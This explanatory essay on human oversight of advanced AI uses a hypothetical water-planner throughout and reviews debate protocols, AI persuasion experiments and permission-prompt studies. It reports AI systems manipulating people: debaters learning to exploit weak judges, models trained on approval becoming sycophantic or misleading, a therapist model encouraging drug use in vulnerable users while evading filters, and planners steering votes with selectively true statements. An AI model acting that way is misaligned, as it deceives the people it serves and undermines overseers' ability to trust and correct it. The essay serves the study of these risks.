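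The million-step calculation avoids this problem because the rival can check any part of it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can rely on a debate only if the argument is small enough for the debaters to find a mistake, or robust enough to hold up despite a few mistakes. They believe many important decisions can't be justified either way. Amplification has the same weakness, since the minister might give approval based on 999 true answers and one false one.

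### Giving the critic an easier job

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make debaters write out their entire argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol in which an honest debater with limited computing power can win. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025) point out that writing everything out loses the main advantage of the halving procedure, which is that debaters have to spell out only a small part of the argument.

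Their alternative keeps the debate short but gives the critic an easier job. One system, the prover, splits its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim and each combination of claims is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator has rated it too low, too high or about right. They repeat this with smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. If the prover named the right direction, it earns points in proportion to the estimator's error, and if it named the wrong one, it loses points. In earlier rounds, it can also earn points by exposing inconsistencies between the estimates.

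Suppose the prover makes ten claims about the dam, one of them is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90 percent chance of being true and add that exactly one is false, so the dam is unsafe. The prover might object that a particular claim deserves more than 90 percent. Nine times in ten it will be right and gain 0.1 points, because the estimate was off by that much. The tenth time, it will lose 0.9 points. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the estimator has defeated the false argument without finding the mistake.

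Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this against any dishonest prover without vastly more computing power than the prover. However, the computing power the proof allows the estimator includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each stage. That factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten, so in practice the prover has to split its argument into a few claims at a time.

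This protection makes it harder for an honest prover to win. If all ten claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, a dishonest estimator can still give each a 90 percent chance and insist that one is false. The prover can show that any single estimate was too low, but only by 0.1. The proof's guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore holds only if its argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probability of each claim have only a small effect on the conclusion.

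Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For an argument that needs all of its 1,000 claims, ρ is 1,000, so an error rate of just 0.1 percent per claim could be enough to make the conclusion wrong. ρ is much lower for an argument that a drug works because two thirds of the published studies found that it does. Removing that majority would mean overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

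The guarantee also requires the honest prover to know the answer to every claim that comes up and the person at the end to judge correctly. Three additional authors found an error in the paper's main theorem and corrected it in a July 2026 revision by redefining stability. The results remain purely mathematical.

If the only argument for the dam is unstable, the protocol rejects that argument even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which is reasonable when rejecting the argument means that no dam is built. It is less reassuring when the argument is that an existing dam is about to fail.

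### Experiments with debate judges

Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed. Early results were mixed. In 2022, Bowman and others studied whether AI assistants could bring non-experts closer to expert judgment. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two studies from 2024 that reached different conclusions about debate. Khan and others found that it helped when the debaters could see evidence hidden from the judge. Kenton and others found little or no benefit when a weak judge could see everything. Both studies used models that are now well out of date.

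The newer experiments compare more methods. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) used 100 primary-school maths problems, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Stronger models, some with a calculator, argued for the answers, and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, judged. The researchers measured how much more a system gains by arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one. A score of 2 means the judge always accepts the correct answer and never the wrong one, and 0 means a system gains equally from arguing for either answer.

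| What the judge did | Advantage of arguing for the truth |
|---|---|
| Read a debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Answered without help | 1.24 |
| Read one argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Questioned one system that argued for one side (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did best, but only slightly better than leaving the judge alone. Questioning made the judge much easier to fool, which is more striking because most proposals for control through dialogue are built on a person questioning a single AI system about its plan. But the researchers call their experiment small and demonstrative, and a person might ask better questions than GPT-4o mini did.

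Elasky and colleagues tested harder problems in a May 2026 study, again with AI judges. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. The critic was free to say what it believed, and so was the proposer in the consultancy condition, which had no critic.

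Debate raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In those three pairings, judges were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution than after consultancy.

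Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. One unsuccessful judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts under consultancy. With a critic, this fell to 16 to 31 percent, and the judge mostly summarised the two sides' arguments. A minister advised by a critic might also do less of her own checking. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

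They also found that a single critique helped as much as a full debate. Reviewing the dam would then take much less work, since the minister would need only the plan and one independent criticism of it. However, long debates are meant for problems too large to judge after one objection, and the problems they tested may have been too small to need more. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give a similar explanation for why extra rounds made no difference on their maths problems.

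The best evidence about human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers recruited 507 people online and used claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. AI models judged the same debates.

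| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly helped people, and consultancy didn't. But the two groups started ten points apart, and the main tests compared each group with its own starting point, so the evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than it appears from the table. After a debate, people were right 57.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, which is too low to rely on for a decision such as approving a dam. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate did better, at 74 percent.

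The results for AI judges were more mixed than the study's title implies. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy and greatly reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, and both changes were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, but this could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed models to begin with a true or false belief about the topic, debate improved GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10. Many of the models probably knew the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

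For people, voting worked better than discussion. Participants who discussed the debate in groups were right 63 percent of the time beforehand and 62 percent afterwards. In panels of copies of one AI model, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of different models, they gave in more often when they were wrong. If people behave the same way, 500 residents judging a debate about the dam should probably vote before they discuss it, and they should come from more than one part of the region.

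The researchers in this study also assigned the statements that the debaters defended. A superintelligent system could choose the falsehood it found easiest to defend, so an average over assigned statements may understate how often it would fool people. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that no outside experts checked the statements.

### Disputes about values

The benchmark, the May study and the October study all used questions with set answers, and none tested a question of value. Carro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used subjective questions. Such an experiment can measure which arguments persuade people, but not whether debate makes them more accurate, unless somebody has decided what the right answer is.

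Debate could still help with a decision about values by settling the facts. The planner and its rival might start out disagreeing about the whole dam, then agree on how much water it would store, how long it would last and how many homes it would flood. They might then disagree only about whether cheaper water is worth flooding those homes. Residents of the city and the valley could understand this question equally well and still disagree. Debate could not settle it as it might settle a disputed calculation, because the question has no correct answer.

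Irving and colleagues foresaw that someone might trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's first answers tend to be biased and testing whether longer debates reduce the bias. This test would only work where researchers already agree on what counts as bias.

The lack of an answer key matters most when developers train systems through debate. Carro and colleagues describe two such studies from 2026. In one, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. Reward hacking is when a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In the other, debate training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Researchers can detect this in mathematics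 by comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct answers, but they would have no correct answers to use if a planner learned to exploit residents' weaknesses in debates about what the valley is worth.

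## The case that the system would steer the people

Sceptics of human-in-the-loop dialogue think a superintelligent system would steer people's answers, so the dialogue wouldn't give people control over it. They argue that participants are part of the world the system acts on, just as rivers and concrete are. A planner that can predict how much water a valley will collect could also predict how residents will react to a sentence. If it gains from their approval, it has a reason to look for wording that will persuade them to give it.

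The argument depends on four conditions. One answer must serve the system's goal better than another, the system's messages must affect which answer people give, the system must be able to predict those effects, and its goal must not count against exploiting them. The system doesn't have to be malicious or break any rule. Obeying people's answers gives it more reason to influence them, because a system that could ignore the answers could pursue its goal whatever people said.

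Suppose residents prefer the dam to the desalination plant by 60 percent to 40 when they read a neutral description, and other accurate descriptions can raise or lower support for either option by up to 15 points. A planner that wants the plant can choose the accurate description most favourable to the plant and get 55 percent of the vote for it. A planner that wants the dam can get 75 percent for the dam from the same residents. Both planners tell the truth and obey the vote, but the first builds the plant and the second builds the dam.

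The residents still keep some control. If they had preferred the dam by 70 to 30, the best description would have raised support for the plant only to 45 percent, and the plant would have lost. The planner can therefore determine the outcome only when opinion is fairly close. Sceptics expect this 15-point shift to grow as systems get better at persuasion, until few questions have a majority large enough to withstand it.

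### Steering with true statements

In amplification, a person who can't read all the evidence relies on AI assistants to summarise it and to predict what each policy would do. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objects that whoever writes the summaries and predictions can push her towards any decision. Forbidding lies doesn't prevent this, because an assistant could truthfully tell the water minister either that the dam will flood 140 homes or that it will flood fewer than 1 percent of the region's 20,000 homes.

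If the assistants all had the same bias and could sway the minister, they would push her in the same direction without having to conspire. Armstrong also describes how a talent for persuasion could develop by accident. Suppose the minister asks several assistants for a plan and stops as soon as she gets one she likes. If developers train the next assistants on the results, the training will favour whichever kind wins her approval fastest. If she starts checking for manipulative assistants, the training will favour the ones that look honest, some of which may not be.

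In reply, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, pointed out that amplification relies on the assistants being corrigible. The hope is that corrigibility tolerates training errors better than learned values do, though he allowed that this might prove false. Armstrong had repeatedly tried and failed to make that kind of corrigibility work. He also thinks that "give her an accurate and informative summary" is not a precise instruction. People's preferences are often vague and contradictory, so any summary, even an honest assistant's, may settle them one way or another.

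True information can steer even a perfectly rational listener if someone else chooses which information to gather. Suppose the plant is worth building only if the seabed is stable. The minister thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is, and she will approve the plant if her estimate reaches 50 percent. A thorough survey would win her approval 30 percent of the time.

The planner instead orders a cruder survey, which always passes a stable seabed but also passes an unstable one three times in seven. The site passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. If it passes, the chance that the seabed is stable is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50 percent, which is just enough for the minister to approve the plant. She now approves it 60 percent of the time, although she knows exactly how the survey works and nobody has misreported the result.

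Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) tested whether AI systems could learn it by rewarding a small model for changing another model's beliefs. The small model became more persuasive, partly by including more information. It was still less persuasive than the largest models, and the study had no human listeners.

A script could ban manipulation while allowing honest argument, but somebody would have to tell them apart. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits people's biases or misrepresents information. They admit that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. A fitness coach might cite good evidence for exercise while making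 a client ashamed of his body. Rational persuasion can also do harm if the facts are incomplete, as when somebody who doesn't know about a child's allergy persuades the parent to serve a nutritious meal that triggers it.

### When preferences themselves change

The residents in the 60 to 40 example have an opinion that a neutral description would reveal. The problem is harder if the planner can change what the residents want. A resident might reject the planner's methods beforehand but approve of them afterwards, and it is then unclear whether the methods were manipulative.

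Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most models of AI decisions score every outcome with one fixed reward function, which represents what the person wants. In their model, the person has a changing "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences, and each state has its own reward function. The reward functions of two states can give the same action different scores, and nothing in the mathematics determines which score should count.

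In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He scores the first at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, showing him three is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so it does better by converting him than by leaving him alone.

Counting only Bob's original preferences would protect him, but this rule fails in other cases. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition would push him into writing poetry and keep him at it even after he came to hate the life. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when he encountered the system, it would have worked to keep him one.

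Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a flaw in each:

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| The person's at the start | The system holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on them, and may still influence people badly |
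| The person's at each moment, with a ban on influencing how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's at the next step only | Influence that works immediately, such as a misleading headline, still pays |
| One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| All the sets the person could come to have | The system may act only if none of them would prefer inaction, so it often can't act |

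An approval-directed agent judges its plans by what people think of them now, so it has a version of the problem with starting preferences. If a resident refused in March to hear about desalination, the agent would not tell her about it, even though she might have been glad by June that it had.

The last rule in the table is the most cautious. It guarantees that no version of the person is worse off than if the system had done nothing, but in a drought, doing nothing lets the reservoirs run dry. The rule also requires describing how the residents' opinions would have developed without the planner, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is hard to define in practice.

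An audit could also miss a slow change in preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's wishes towards its own ends while appearing to serve them. If the planner talked to the residents for ten years and then held a vote, an auditor who compared the project with the residents' wishes might find a perfect match, even if the planner had shaped those wishes.

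### How persuasive AI systems already are

The best measurements of AI persuasion come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people talked to human or AI persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

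The human persuaders had good reason to try. The best performers in every group except the random members of the public could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and prepared for about eight paid hours. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. The table gives average changes in agreement, in points out of 100:

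| Human persuaders | Change they produced, compared with the control group | Lead of the AI over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, against an AI held to human length and speed | 9.7 | 0.0 |

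The last row matters most for human-in-the-loop control. Without restrictions, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The margin of error was under two points either way, so the AI could still have had a small lead, but not one of four points.

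The advantage of current systems therefore seems to come mostly from how much they can say. Under the restriction, factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation across 13 groups, so it doesn't prove that extra claims change minds. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the claims were false. This gives little reason to expect that residents would notice if the planner's facts were wrong.

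A limit on length and speed is an encouraging defence, but the restricted AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, as much as the coached debaters did. The researchers had also instructed it to persuade by providing information, a strategy that had proved effective in earlier work without such limits. Another strategy might work better in 50 words, and a superintelligent system would be well equipped to find it.

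The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a control conversation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

### Persuading a volunteer and persuading an official

These participants had agreed to be in a study. They lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and at most £1 in the charity experiment. A water minister has to defend her decision to colleagues, voters and perhaps a court. She has probably heard the main arguments before, and she knows that the planner is asking for permission. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0), so knowledge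 may offer a little protection.

An average change of 13 points also wouldn't reverse every decision. A minister whose support for the plant starts at 20 out of 100 would still refuse at 33. But an average doesn't show how many people changed sides. Among participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of people.

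In other ways, an official may be an easier target than a crowd of volunteers. The planner has to persuade only one person, once. It might work with her every day for years and learn which arguments she finds hard to resist, whereas the AI in the experiments met strangers. It could also keep trying. If each conversation independently had a 5 percent chance of changing her mind, the chance of at least one success in 20 conversations would be 64 percent. A script for officials therefore needs a limit on how often the system may ask again after a refusal.

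Her office could also give her a rule, such as refusing any plant that would raise the average bill by more than 10 percent. Rhetoric about the valley wouldn't change whether a plan broke that rule. But if the planner supplied the bill estimate, she would have the problem with summaries that Armstrong described. The experiments didn't test rules of this kind or officials trained to resist persuasion.

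*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes a little closer to an official's situation because some decisions in it had real stakes. It covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measured how often a model used manipulative techniques separately from whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Both measures would be useful for testing a water-planning system, since a system that used few recognisable manipulative techniques might still sway officials.

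### Systems that learn from approval

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI systems to persuade. A planner might learn to persuade without being instructed to if its developers trained it on people's approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how this can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training can teach the model to flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

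*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known and most disputed experiment on this subject. People had three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to questions about a text, or programs it had written. After the model was trained with RLHF, people approved more of its work, though it was hardly more accurate, and they were much more likely to accept wrong answers.

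But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, blame major bugs in the code for much of what Wen and colleagues found. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't deny that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll has co-written other studies that support this idea. Still, the original results are weak evidence unless somebody replicates them.

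In one of those other studies, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. A model acting as a therapist learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would reward it for this. When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everybody else. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language didn't detect the change. A water planner that had learned to do this could treat 490 residents honestly and manipulate the ten whose votes it needed.

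Later studies find that pressure to persuade also makes models less truthful. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small models only for changing a simulated listener's belief. The models became more persuasive but also invented more evidence. In one set of tests with stubborn listeners, fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues more generally that models which exploit their reward become indifferent to the truth. One result is "paltering", or misleading people with true statements, which Armstrong feared the minister's assistants would do.

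These training studies show that ordinary training can produce manipulative strategies when such strategies earn a reward. The studies used simulated listeners, which may be easier to fool than people, so it is less certain how often people would reward these strategies.

### Limiting what the system can say, and when

Some training methods, such as MONA, try to remove the system's reward for influencing people. A script can instead restrict the influence itself, whatever the system's goals are.

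The restriction works because the more wordings a system can choose from, the more it gains by choosing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, made models more persuasive by generating at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sending the one another model predicted would be most convincing. Suppose the effects of accurate descriptions of the dam and the plant on the vote follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the planner can predict each effect perfectly. On average, the best of two descriptions would gain the planner about 3 points, the best of 12 about 8, and the best of 400 about 15.

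The planner could turn a 60 to 40 vote for the dam into a win for the plant if it had 400 descriptions to choose from, but it would usually fail if it had only two. If officials wrote a single description in advance, the planner couldn't sway the vote through its choice of words, although the officials might introduce a bias of their own. Researchers could also test every message on people beforehand if the planner were limited to a short list, but they couldn't test every possible 50-word message.

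If the wording were fixed, the planner might fill in a form giving the project's price, its capacity in a dry year and the number of homes it would flood. Somebody else would have to check the figures. The planner could still choose which projects to propose and perhaps when to propose them. But if it can't improve its wording, the main way left to win more votes is to improve the project, for example by rehousing the valley's residents nearby. The proposals are meant to encourage such improvements, but not ones that privately reward the official who decides.

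The drawback is that a form can't answer questions. A resident who wonders whether the dam would survive an earthquake needs an explanation, and the planner may be the only source of one. People learn less from the system as the channel narrows, so this defence suits simple choices better than plans that people need help to understand.

Delay is another defence. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. If a planner's 15-point gain faded at the same rate, only about 2 points would remain, and the plant would get 42 percent in a second vote and lose.

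A second vote would help only if the planner couldn't talk to the residents again shortly before it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a single conversation, or a few at most, and don't know whether repeated conversations would make it last. Waiting could also do harm, since a region that gives its residents ten months to reconsider may run out of water.

### Whether an adviser could spot manipulation

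The minister could have her own AI read the planner's messages first and warn her about their intended effect, instead of restricting the planner. Paul Christiano has suggested this kind of protection, and Wei Dai challenged him to explain how it would work.

Dai imagined an attacker whose AI talks to Christiano for as long as it takes to convert him to some ideology, while avoiding anything his filters would flag. The conversation might look like an ordinary discussion of ethics, and Dai asked how the defending AI could tell the two apart.

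Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. An attacker that generates many messages and sends the one most likely to work has to predict how each would affect its target. A defender with equal ability can make the same prediction and warn the target that the message is likely to lead to a mistake. The defender only needs to predict what the message would do, even if it can't tell whether the sender is malicious.

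This argument is strongest when the message leads to a clear mistake. If the planner writes that the plant has run for five years without a breakdown, and the minister is about to conclude that it's reliable in a drought, an adviser can point out that none of those years was dry. Dai was more worried about philosophical questions, where neither the target nor the defending AI may know what a mistake looks like. Whether cheaper water is worth the loss of a valley is a similar question. An adviser could predict that a message would make the minister favour the plant, but be unable to tell whether the message had misled her or helped her think.

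Christiano had a partial answer. One persuasive message might be a coincidence, but if message after message pushed in the same direction, the target's AI adviser would begin to notice a pattern. He conceded that the attacker still has an advantage, because it has seen the messages it rejected and knows that it picked the most persuasive one. The adviser sees only the messages that arrive, so it may not be able to tell whether somebody selected them for their effect or whether honest discussion leads to the same conclusion. Christiano thought the adviser would have this problem only when the right answer depended on something that other people knew and the target and her adviser didn't. That may be common in a dispute over a valley, since the minister has never lived there.

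Dai also worried that a filter that treats unexpected opinions as a sign of manipulation would hinder honest people, by making it harder for anyone to change their mind and persuade others. Moral progress would then depend on which opinions the filters let through. Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects rather than by how unusual it was for the speaker. He also expected people to put off the hardest moral questions until the dangerous period of rapid technological change was over, but a government can't put off a decision about its water that long.

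The study by Williams and colleagues offers some evidence about advisers. They used another AI model, GPT-4o mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The filtering often reduced harmful behaviour but sometimes made manipulation subtler. A booking assistant had learned to claim it had bought a ticket when the purchase had failed. With the filter, it stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

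The researchers had chosen the filter for its better judgement, so the trained model didn't need superior ability to get past it. This counts against the idea that equal skill is enough, but it isn't decisive, because the filter judged whether the assistant's behaviour looked harmful, whereas Christiano's defender would predict what each message would do to the user. Against a superintelligent planner, the defender would also have to be superintelligent, and the minister would need a reason to trust it. If the same company had trained both systems in the same way, they might share the bias that worried Armstrong.

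### A test with two planners

An experiment could measure how far a system steers people even if nobody knows the right answer. Researchers would give one planner the goal of winning approval for the dam and an equally capable planner the goal of winning approval for the plant. They would randomly assign participants to the planners and make both planners follow the same script. If the participants' preferences determined the result, both groups would vote nearly the same way. In the earlier example, 75 percent would approve the dam under one planner and 45 percent under the other, so the planner's goal would account for 30 points of the result.

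The researchers could then add each defence in turn and see how much of the gap it removed. To test Christiano's claim, they would give every participant an adviser as capable as the planner and repeat the experiment with increasingly capable pairs of systems. The gap should stay small as both systems improve if Christiano is right, but grow, especially for questions about values, if Dai's worry is justified. The participants should include officials with authority and something to lose, and the researchers should question them again months later.

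A large gap would be more conclusive than a small one. If today's systems could steer trained officials despite every defence, a superintelligent system presumably could too, and the sceptics would have won the argument. If the gap stayed near zero, proponents would still have to show that it would remain there for a system more persuasive than any tested.

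## Whether human attention can keep up

A superintelligent planner could ask people too many questions, or questions that are too hard for them. If it asks permission for every valve it turns, its overseers can hire more people to answer. Hiring won't help if the question is whether the rock under a dam will hold and nobody can follow the evidence.

Having enough staff doesn't guarantee oversight either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight, such as expertise, labour and monitoring tools, from the oversight people actually carry out, because an organisation may leave its capacity unused. Similarly, an official may have every question on her screen without reading any of them.

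### Three thousand people at every hour

Suppose an organisation runs 30,000 agents at once, each agent asks one question every ten minutes, and each answer takes a minute. Each agent then needs a tenth of somebody's time, so 3,000 people have to be answering at all times. A week has 168 hours, so the organisation would need 12,600 employees working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. It would also need spare staff, because questions don't arrive evenly and the queue would keep growing if everybody were busy every minute.

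All three numbers are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If each agent asked one question an hour, 500 people would be enough. If each answer took ten minutes, the organisation would need 30,000 people, one for each agent. Faster agents also reach their next question sooner, so the demand for answers can rise even if the number of agents stays the same.

Slow human answers also delay the work. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and cites Amdahl's law, which says that the time saved by speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If a project takes nine days of work and one day of review, it will still take a day even if AI systems do the work instantly. As agents get faster, an organisation can save a larger share of the project's time by reviewing less.

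### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tested how carefully people answer such questions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

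The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews an agent's riskier actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If commands had needed approval from both the tester and the model, 943 would have failed, only six more than with the model alone.

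People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

These results warrant caution. Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

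The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a model that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic had earlier tested auto mode on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work and found that it blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that people tire of confirming actions, but pointed out that auto mode had let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

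Independent research using other kinds of evidence supports the general picture. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effects of the command clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. However, incident reports can't show how often review works, because people rarely report mistakes they catch in time.

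*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. It also notes that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are as careful when deciding whether to approve its actions.

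### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But together with the experiment, the two rates suggest that people think harder about plans than about commands.

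This may be because plans arrive less often, and because rejecting one before the work starts wastes little effort. Plans also give users more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval designs, finds that plans and previews of file changes are the most informative, and that the most common kind of prompt, a single line with a raw command, is the least. If the extra information is the main reason, better prompts would help even if there were just as many of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each prompt should show whether the user could undo the action.

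A high rejection rate doesn't show that people notice danger, though. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design. Anthropic's experiment hid dangerous commands only in permission prompts, so it can't show how many people would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

For the water planner, the contrast is a reason to ask residents about the dam rather than each valve. Most residents can form an opinion on whether to flood the valley. But a readable plan for a dam could not list every step, and a line such as "prepare the site" might cover anything from surveying the land to demolishing a village.

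Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences. Without a screen like this, the planner could lower the reservoir by a few centimetres a week, with permission each time, until the region had to accept whichever project was quickest to build.

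### Asking less, and who decides what to ask

A system can consult people less often without necessarily becoming unsafe. *The Oversight Game* (2025) proves that, in a formal model where oversight carries a penalty, a system can keep oversight to a minimum and still satisfy safety guarantees if the situation has the right structure. In practice, someone or something has to choose which questions to ask people.

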